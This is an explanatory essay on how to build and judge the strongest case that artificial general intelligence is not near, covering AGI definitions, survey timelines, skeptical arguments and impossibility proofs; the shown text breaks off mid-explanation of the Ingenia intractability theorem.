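# The strongest case that artificial general intelligence is not near, and how to build and judge it

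## What "AGI is not near" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or nearly all intellectual or economically valuable tasks at human level. "General" distinguishes it from programs that do only one thing, however well, such as chess engines. During the 1990s, when AI research was out of favour, a small group of researchers rallied around the idea. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by September 2026 the term had guided trillions of dollars of investment and its meaning had shifted.

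A forecast of when AGI will arrive is usually called a timeline. A good one gives a probability for each date, because "AGI in 2035" leaves open whether the forecaster would be surprised by 2030 or 2060. Skeptics about near-term AGI have long timelines, or none at all, for very different reasons. To steelman a position, usually one you don't hold, is to build the strongest version of it to test your own. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 can use a steelman of skepticism to check plans that depend on that date. A skeptic can use one to see which of her arguments would hold up against a well-informed opponent.

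### Four definitions

Much depends on which AGI the skeptic says is far off. Four definitions come up again and again in debates about timelines:

- Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that ran an essay contest on the subject, asked how likely it was that by January 1, 2043 someone would develop AI that people can train, quickly and affordably, to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less."
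- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, means by AGI "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The wording comes from its charter of 2018.
- Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."
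- In the same survey they asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which exists once machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people do.

OpenAI's definition is the least demanding in breadth, since "most" could mean a bare majority, and it sets no limit on cost. A system that outperformed people at 60% of all work, at ten times their wages, would qualify. Open Philanthropy requires "nearly all" and caps the cost, but it asks only whether developers could train such a system, so AGI could exist by its definition before anyone had put it to work. In a footnote, it called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept" and welcomed essays about related ideas, because it was mainly interested in the danger from advanced systems.

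The two survey definitions exempt only work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, so a single trade that is hard to automate can keep them from being met. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. HLMI requires that ability, but OpenAI's threshold could be met without it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, gives a more exact threshold, which is met when machines do more than 90% of the tasks in a standard catalogue of occupations better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

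Money has also depended on the definition. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. Under the version they signed in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any OpenAI announcement that it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Hanna and Bender think that the definitions mostly suit the people who propose them and that the term refers to no particular technology. If they are right, "AGI is not near" is as empty as "AGI is near", and a skeptic who wants to argue about dates must first choose a definition.

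The choice of definition can move a forecast by almost 70 years. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, of whom 1,714 answered the question about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. It gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Yet the two terms describe nearly the same event. An occupation is a complex task, or a bundle of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every occupation too. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

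Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several guesses. The gap also appeared in their earlier surveys, and in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) the forecast for full automation was already 122 years away. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. This last guess is plausible because researchers have made a similar mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization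 RAND that language models drafted and the human authors checked, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording rules out that reading, but if four researchers missed this, some respondents probably did too.

So a skeptic who quotes 2116 and an optimist who quotes 2047 are quoting the same survey. Until someone explains the 69-year gap, the later date is weak evidence that AGI is far away, because an unknown part of the gap comes from how people read the question. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

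### The dispute over whether AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AGI had already arrived in the form of large language models. These are the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn to predict the next word of a text and acquire many other abilities in the process. The commentary began from a common informal definition of AGI, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

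Chen and colleagues judge machines by their behaviour, as people judge one another. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the essay, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, where another team found that people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve either. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models meet the lower two, and that this is more than anyone demands of a person. They deny that general intelligence requires perfection, a body, independent goals or a human way of thinking. They also regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not part of its definition.

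In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, which high scores on well-known tests do not establish. They add that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In one comparison, language models often matched human judges in rating the reliability of news sources, but gave confident verdicts where people held back because the evidence was thin. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans.

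This disagreement is partly about facts, especially how well models cope with novelty, but it is mostly about what "AGI" means. On the meaning, Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a strong point about shifting standards and a weaker one about mechanism. If general intelligence requires the right inner process, machines could take over every job on earth and AGI might still not exist, which would reassure few people who worry about timelines. Chen and colleagues could be right in every detail and AGI, as Open Philanthropy's question defines it, could still be decades away, because they make no claims about cost or most kinds of paid work.

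The same problem arose again in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser suggests sorting out such claims by separating generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were barely articulate but, in the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, already general. A skeptic who tells Agüera y Arcas that AGI is decades away is disagreeing with him about what counts as AGI, and not yet about when it will arrive.

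### The case for near AGI

Four terms recur in the argument. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's prediction error falls by a roughly predictable amount as developers increase compute, data and the model's size. It does not specify how much useful ability a given reduction in error produces. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do them.

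People who expect AGI soon rely on a chain of five claims, and Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* sets out most of them. First, inputs keep growing. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which is about the same increase as from the barely coherent GPT-2 of 2019 to GPT-4. Second, measured performance keeps rising. Models master benchmarks faster than researchers can write new ones, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that time horizons were doubling every seven months, and faster in 2024 and 2025. Third, missing abilities arrive. Proponents grant that today's systems lack things that people have, but reply that a few years ago the list included writing a sound paragraph. Fourth, AI speeds up AI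 research. Once systems can do the work of the engineers who build them, a company can run vast numbers of copies day and night, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that such research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. Fifth, AI systems take over most work, because software spreads at once through the cloud and employers have every incentive to use it where it is better and cheaper.

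The links support one another. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI research might be the only ability developers need to automate, since automated researchers could then work on the rest. A skeptic who shows that current models lack some ability therefore also has to explain why faster research would not supply it. The number of links the argument needs again depends on the definition. Under Open Philanthropy's wording, AGI has arrived once developers can build the system, though it may not take over work until later.

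### Four skeptical claims

Someone who says AGI is not near may mean that it is impossible, that present methods cannot reach it, that it will come later than some stated date, or that very capable systems will come soon but will not replace most human work until much later.

Impossibility is a claim about every machine that anyone could ever build, so no list of present failures can support it. Supporting it requires arguing from principle that some ability lies beyond machines, and then showing that AGI, on the chosen definition, requires that ability. The second step is easy to forget. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, revives the old objection that a large enough look-up table could return a fitting answer to anything typed into it without being at all intelligent. This is a reason not to infer intelligence from behaviour alone. It doesn't show that machines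 will fail to produce the behaviour, and OpenAI's definition and the two survey definitions require only performance.

To show that present methods cannot reach AGI, a skeptic needs evidence of a ceiling, meaning an ability that the definition requires and that barely improves as developers add compute, data and better training. The skeptic must also define "present methods", since language models now call on other software to cover their weak spots. Even strong evidence of a ceiling doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because somebody may find another method next year or in fifty years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, can therefore point to unsolved problems and still expect AGI soon without contradicting himself. In April 2026 he named continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use), memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved. In October,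 according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he cut his estimate for AGI from three to five years away to two or three. He may well be wrong, and he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take notice.

The claim that AGI will come later than a given date is about the speed of progress. Supporting it requires estimates of how fast chips, money, data and ideas will accumulate and how much of each AGI requires, as well as evidence of how similar forecasts have fared. The claim could be true even if present methods are good enough, because the necessary power stations might not be built in time. It also needs a probability, because two people who give AGI by 2043 a 5% and a 40% chance can both say that it probably won't come by then, but they should prepare quite differently.

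AI could replace human work slowly even if nearly everything its proponents say about the technology is true. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. The evidence for or against slow replacement concerns firms, laws, costs and earlier technologies. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so such long delays may not apply to AI.

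A proof that AGI is impossible would also show that present methods cannot produce it and that it will not arrive by any date. Evidence for one of the other claims does not support another as readily, although writers often treat it as if it did. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, along with evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. They find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But slow adoption would keep the numbers small even if the systems were as capable as Chen and colleagues believe. A skeptic who uses productivity figures as evidence about what machines can do has to show that firms would have adopted a more capable machine by now.

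## Seven tests for a skeptical argument

### How to build a steelman

After choosing a claim to defend, a skeptic has to test it against the objections of people who disagree. The best-known rules for this come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credits them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in *Seven Tools for Thinking*. A critic should first restate the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything learned from the target before starting to criticize. According to LSE's *Rapoport’s Rules for critically handling literature and reviewing articles* (2017), Rapoport never wrote the rules down, and Dennett reconstructed them from memory.

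Dennett worries that critics who hunt for hidden contradictions slide into parody, which amuses their supporters and misses the real dispute. He also thinks charity makes criticism stronger. In a passage that LSE quotes, he writes that an honest but failed search for a defensible reading "can be even more devastating than an angry hatchet job." In the debate about timelines, the first rule means a skeptic must describe the five-link case for near AGI in terms that someone like Hassabis would accept, including the point that automated AI research might supply whatever abilities are still missing.

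The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check, the ideological Turing test, at Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but that conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet against him. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan regarded success as "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", though not a perfect one. A skeptic about AGI could take the test by posing as someone who expects it by 2030, and a believer could pose as a skeptic.

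The test is harder to run than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian blogger reported that most readers found his imitation of a liberal unconvincing. But they already knew who he was, and he had left out much of the aggressive rhetoric they expected. Judges may therefore mark a contestant down for tone when the reasoning is sound. More importantly, a skeptic who describes the case for near AGI perfectly could still argue against it badly, so the skeptic's own argument needs separate tests.

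### The tests

Each of the seven tests below draws on a source or on ordinary logic, but they don't appear as a set in any of the sources. An argument that fails a test may still have a true conclusion.

1. It names a definition, a date and a probability. Without all three, nobody can tell whether two people disagree, or find out later who was right. This follows from the distinctions that Sarma and colleagues draw between kinds of AGI and stages of its arrival. The author of *Views on when AGI comes*, a skeptic, gives a median of "2075ish", which means an even chance by about that year, and a long tail of later dates in case civilization collapses or AGI proves extremely hard to make. The author admits that the numbers are little better than guesses, but with a definition attached they pass. "AGI is decades away" fails, because it gives no definition, no probability and only the vaguest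 of dates.

2. It answers the best opposing case. Dennett advises critics of any field to "go after the good stuff or leave it alone", since refuting a weak argument leaves the strong one standing. Sarma and colleagues describe a version of skepticism that passes. It holds that current systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the designs that would reach it, because doing so takes conceptual leaps that they can't reliably make. If so, automated research will not fill the gaps. For a failure, see *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its author addresses a reader who predicts AGI by 2030 because of a science-fiction film, a favourite internet personality and a program that is good at Fortnite. Refuting that reader does nothing to the argument from scaling laws.

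3. It says why the obstacle will last. Sarma and colleagues note that models fail on tasks unlike their training data and reason inconsistently over many steps, but that researchers dispute whether more scaling will cure this. A skeptic who only lists such failures hasn't yet said anything about 2035. The argument from scarce data does better. Developers may use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, by an estimate that Sarma and colleagues cite, and people will not write much faster because AI companies want more to train on. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and only secondarily about the systems. If they are right, a claim that some obstacle will last may rest on a general view of progress, which the skeptic should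 state so that others can dispute it.

4. It does not prove too much. If the same reasoning would rule out something that exists, one of its steps is wrong, even if nobody can find which. This is ordinary logic. The author of the LessWrong post infers from decades of work by thousands of people that AGI probably has no easy path. In 2015 a pessimist could have said the same about the board game go, and a year later the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. A skeptic passes by arguing that machines need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, and that AGI must wait for a better method of learning. That is compatible with the existence of human brains and with everything that current models can do.

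5. It names results that would weaken it. Otherwise its supporters can keep it whatever happens. For each dispute they cover, Sarma and colleagues set out what evidence would help to resolve it. On whether scaling is enough, they would watch models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If those models cope with unfamiliar reasoning problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps, the case for a ceiling weakens. A skeptic who accepts that condition passes. The author of *Views on when AGI comes* has more trouble. Asked what a language model could do within three years that would shorten the timeline, the author names understanding things deeply enough to find new analogies for them, but adds that an example of a model making an analogy wouldn't count without more context. This is an honest answer from someone who claims only a rough grasp of the ability in question,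 but it doesn't tell anyone what to look for.

6. It considers ways around the obstacle and counts no reason twice. Sarma and colleagues report the objection that highly capable systems could get around apparent bottlenecks, and they treat it as an open question whether synthetic data, meaning text that models produce for training, can replace human writing. A skeptic who predicts a data shortage and ignores synthetic data therefore fails. One who argues that synthetic data helps mainly where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, passes. If she then adds slow progress in medicine or law as a second obstacle, she has to make sure that it isn't merely a result of the first. Double counting does most damage when a skeptic multiplies the probabilities of several obstacles, because the same reason then lowers the total twice.

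7. It uses current evidence. While Sarma and colleagues were writing their review, four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days. The author of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* points to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant as a low bar for AI systems, as evidence of how neural networks differ from ordinary people. By February 20, 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85% on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. The author never claimed that the puzzles tested for AGI, and high scores may partly reflect familiarity with the format, but the argument now needs different evidence. The claim that systems lack continual learning can still pass if the skeptic checks it against the newest models. Hassabis listed it as unsolved in April 2026.

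### A worked example

*Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable* was written by someone who expected AGI within a decade or two and wanted to simulate an intelligent, well-informed critic of that belief. A comment under the post dates it to about 16 months after GPT-3, in late 2021. Four of its arguments bear on when AGI will arrive, and two concern only how dangerous it would be.

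The first argument is that social decline will slow AI research. The author argues that progress depends on dedicated people with free time, that most past progress came from the United States and Britain, and that both countries appear to be in decline. The author suggests that halving the money for AI could move AGI from 2030 to 2060. But if progress were proportional to funding, halving it would double the nine years from 2021 to 2030 and move AGI to 2039. The author gives no reason for the other 21 years, and told a commenter that there might be no Western decline. Funding has since risen. Sarma and colleagues put the spending of four American technology firms on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year.

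The argument from evolution is more interesting. Only one known process has produced anything like general intelligence, and it took billions of years of trial and error across a whole planet. Building AGI might therefore take far more computation than anyone can afford for decades. But evolution also took a very long time to produce flight, and people built aircraft without repeating that process. The post itself partly supports this objection. It compares evolution to a blind programmer who patches old mistakes with new ones, so much of the brain's complexity may be unnecessary. The post also counts the same history twice, as a reason AGI needs huge amounts of computation and again as a reason it needs huge amounts of data.

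Next, the author argues that human intelligence is not general. People are specialists who can do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Even the cleverest person could not deduce the theory of relativity from one picture of a bent blade of grass. So nature has never produced a truly general intelligence, though it has produced fusion reactors (the stars) and animals that don't age. Building a general intelligence might take more resources than evolution spent on people, or might be impossible.

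A commenter called this a strawman. They argued that an AI that could do everything an average person can, ten times as fast, would already have "unbelievable ramifications on the economy", whether or not it could deduce relativity from grass. They added that an AI that matched the most competent human, worked a hundred times as fast and could copy itself instantly would be powerful enough to need careful control. The author agreed, admitted having "failed to sufficiently steelman this argument", and asked how to improve it.

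The fault is that "human intelligence is not general" has two meanings, which make it seem both true and profound. Dennett calls such a statement a deepity. It is true that people can't do every conceivable task, but this is irrelevant because the usual definitions of AGI require only that machines match or outperform people. The claim that people lack the breadth AGI requires would be important if true, but it is false by those same definitions.

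The fourth argument is that most forecasters have a motive to predict fast progress. One commenter made a better argument than any of these, reasoning that computing power per dollar was growing more slowly than before, that algorithms would run out of easy gains, and that investment had levelled off since GPT-3. Together these suggested roughly steady progress and a timeline of 50 years or more. The commenter added that nothing much better than GPT-3 had appeared in 16 months. This argument gave a mechanism and used evidence that was current in 2021, but investment has since surged, so the argument is out of date.

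### Rebuilding the argument from generality

To improve the argument, the skeptic should first replace the superintelligence that deduces physics from grass with AGI as Open Philanthropy defines it, and use Open Philanthropy's date of 2043. Human abilities are then relevant to the argument, so the commenter's objection no longer applies.

The skeptic can still point out that people are specialists. Hardly anyone can wire a house, set a bone and audit a bank. The workforce as a whole does all three because most people can learn a trade from a modest number of examples and some supervised practice. A machine that does nearly all valuable tasks must either come with thousands of trades already learned or learn them as people do.

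She then has to explain why both will stay difficult. Developers train models most effectively where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answers, as in programming. In many other trades, people write little down, employers keep the records private, and feedback is slow. A roofer may not find out about a mistake until two winters later, and a bigger data center doesn't shorten that wait.

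Proponents have two good replies. One is the commenter's point that a system has to learn a trade only once, after which every copy knows it. The skeptic can answer that the same job differs from one firm or town to the next, so each copy would still have much to learn. The other reply is that automated research might find a way for machines to learn from few examples, as brains do. She has only a partial answer to this, that researchers of any kind would need time to try out the method in slow trades. She also shouldn't list the lack of continual learning and the shortage of data about most trades as separate obstacles, since a machine that learned well on the job would collect the data as it worked.

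The skeptic's argument would fail if one system, without special preparation, learned a dozen randomly chosen occupations on the job about as quickly and cheaply as human recruits do. Sarma and colleagues propose revising long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. That result would weaken the argument less, because feedback comes fastest in software.

The rebuilt argument still falls short on current evidence and on probability. Sarma and colleagues cite a test of ten mental abilities on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with critical weaknesses in long-term memory. The weaknesses fit the argument, but the scores date from 2025, and the 30-point gain between the two models counts against the skeptic. The argument also doesn't establish whether the chance of AGI by 2043 is 15% or 60%. For that, she would need to estimate how many trades resist automation,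 and for how long.

### The argument from forecasters' motives

The LessWrong post lists people who gain from talk of AGI, including chip sellers, AI companies, charities that work on AI risk, and journalists. It concludes that most forecasts lean towards fast progress and that an unbiased person would predict "2080 (or some other later year, I don't know)". But the list also includes skeptical researchers who show off by comparing worry about AGI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, so the post identifies motives on both sides.

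*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a scholarly version. It examines statements by leading promoters of AGI and describes a "deep hype" that differs from ordinary hype because its promises are set so far in the future that almost nobody can check them now. The uncertainty keeps investment and attention flowing, and venture capitalists have reason to sustain it because they make their money from bets on things that don't yet exist. This may well explain why people would keep promising AGI even if it were far away, but they would also do so if it were close.

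A calculation shows how much a forecaster's motive can matter. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. An engineer with nothing to gain then predicts it, and she is four times as likely to do so if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The odds rise to 4 to 4, a chance of 50%. If the prediction comes instead from a chief executive who would say the same thing in either case to attract investors, it is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 20%. Anyone who had trusted him as they would the engineer should go back from 50% to 20%, but his motive is no reason to go lower. To argue for a date like 2080, the skeptic needs evidence about chips, data or abilities.

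Motives matter more when interested parties also produce the evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that most of what is known about AI's contribution to AI research comes from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have reasons to overstate it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when the company announced its model's results. Suspicion is useful here because outsiders can repeat the tests, and they often get substantially lower scores than the developers report.

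Sarma and colleagues also call it circular to treat the firms' spending as confirmation of the same firms' forecasts. But forecasts made by other methods have also moved earlier. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This evidence isn't fully independent, because forecasters and laboratory staff share social circles and may share mistakes, but the chip sellers' sales targets can't explain the whole shift. Hype may even bring AGI closer, since optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which speed up the work.

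## Arguments that machines cannot reach general intelligence

Skeptics have tried to prove that AGI is impossible using the study of complex systems, the theory of computation and mathematical logic. All three arguments might also rule out human intelligence, because the brain is a physical object that learns from a finite amount of experience. They can also fail by assuming that AGI must copy a person, when it requires only comparable performance, or by implying that machines cannot do something they have already done.

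Writers easily slip from asking whether a machine can do a task to asking whether it can do it the way a human does. The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* looks back on an earlier essay that defined AGI as a system capable of any intellectual task a human can do. That essay then dropped the word "intellectual", which allowed it to use the example of small boys teasing their mother by saying "bow!" instead of "cow!". Perhaps no machine will ever tease the way a small boy does, but the usual definitions of AGI don't require it.

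### Complex systems and stable distributions

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They defended the argument against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, an organism in its natural and social environment. By this they mean a system that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. Machine learning draws conclusions from samples, which assumes that the process behind the samples stays the same, and these "non-ergodic" systems violate that assumption. They conclude that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of intelligence, either by writing equations or by training a network, and that faster chips won't help because computers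 can only run mathematical models.

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Formally, its possible states can't be divided into separate regions, each with nonzero probability, that the process never leaves. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealized bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely over time to be anywhere in the bottle. In a non-ergodic process, what you observe in one history depends on where it started and what has happened so far.

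They illustrate the difference with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 52 cents. Only about one player in seven has made any money, and a few enormous winners account for the average.

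Yet this gamble is easy to learn. The factors and their odds never change, so anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. So non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent learning. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the conditions of human life keep changing in ways that past data don't reveal.

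A developer trains a model f by minimizing its average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's output for the input xᵢ is from the right answer yᵢ. This average is a good guide to future errors if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. A lender whose model learned from years of rising house prices has no guarantee that it will judge loans well once prices fall. Landgrebe and Smith are right about this, but to establish that machines cannot reach general intelligence, they also need to show that the model will fail and that no better model would succeed.

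Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance, some neural network with a single hidden layer approximates the function to within that tolerance. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks can represent a wide enough range of functions, but reply that the theorem doesn't show whether training on finite data will find the right network. The theorem also covers only a bounded range of inputs and a fixed function, whereas real environments are open and the right response to a situation may change. They are right that the theorem doesn't show that training will succeed, but this isn't evidence that it will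 fail.

The other objection comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems exactly. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the brain's surroundings. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment.

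The number of particles is a good reason not to expect AGI from copying a brain particle by particle. But people who appeal to the principle want to show only that AGI is possible in principle, and problems of measurement don't affect that. Landgrebe and Smith say their view is compatible with simulation in principle, but that nobody can obtain the models in practice. That is a prediction about what people will manage to do, and "never" is very hard to defend. The point about a single course of events would also count against human intelligence. Each living person is a single course of events, and people can't predict an open environment either, yet they hold jobs. A simulation that could do the same would settle most of the dispute.

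Human brains pose a problem for the whole argument. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But people don't have an adequate mathematical model of the world or of one another, so coping with change can't require one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains don't run models at all. Since they deny that the mind contains anything non-physical, however, they would still have to explain which physical feature lets a brain cope with change and why no machine could have it.

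The closest they come to an answer is the claim that intelligent behaviour needs the entire system to work. They point out that drugs that disturb part of the brain already impair its functioning. This shows that brains need their parts, but a machine may have different parts, just as a player piano plays without the hands a pianist needs. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. The comparison helps their opponents, because people use forecasts every day without a model of every gust. Pointing out that a model of human abilities is partial doesn't settle whether it is good enough for most paid work.

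Some of what Landgrebe and Smith rule out has arguably happened already. In a 2021 paper, they used similar reasoning to argue that AI models cannot emulate dialogue, because speakers keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions. Yet people usually took GPT-4.5 for a human in the test Chen and colleagues cite. That result isn't decisive, because a test conversation is much shorter than a working relationship. In 2026 they predicted that tests with fresh data will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that are absent from their training material. Read literally, this is false, because almost any page a user types is a new sequence. Landgrebe and Smith criticize benchmarks partly because answers leak into training data, but they concede that models still get measurable, if more modest, scores on tests that resist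 such leaks. If they mean only that machines fail in situations unlike anything in their training, they need to specify how different those situations must be.

Their point about guarantees still holds. A model that did well on past cases may fail when conditions change, and its past scores can't be used to predict when it will. They note that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. The need for such review could slow the replacement of human work for years. People have no guarantee of coping with change either, but they keep learning. To turn the point into an argument about when general intelligence will arrive, a skeptic would have to measure how far performance falls when conditions change and show that systems that keep learning don't recover.

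Landgrebe and Smith accept that a network could represent the right behaviour, so they disagree with the optimists about whether training on data can produce it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that many skeptical arguments are also about learning from data, including some that seem at first to be about what machines can compute at all. As an example of how quickly such claims can become outdated, he cites a 2020 prediction by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which came out the same year, could do it.

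### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), cognitive scientists and computer scientists assume, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that thinking is a form of computation and that some program behaves as people do. They claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

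They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect example after example of a situation paired with what a person did in it, and the examples contain no errors. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

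Here s is a situation that takes n binary digits to describe, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a human might show in s. A program that chose at random would succeed with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. If people might do any of 4 things out of a possible 16, this probability is 25%. The margin over chance, ε(n), can be as small as 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia therefore has to do only slightly better than guessing, and the method may fail in most attempts as long as it succeeds in a reasonable share of them.

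A problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n³, and as intractable otherwise. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so a method that needs 2ⁿ steps is useless for large problems.

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver can draw strings of n binary digits, each string labeled 0 or 1, and must say which of two cases is true. Either some efficient program of size k or less predicts the label every time, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is promised that one of these cases holds.

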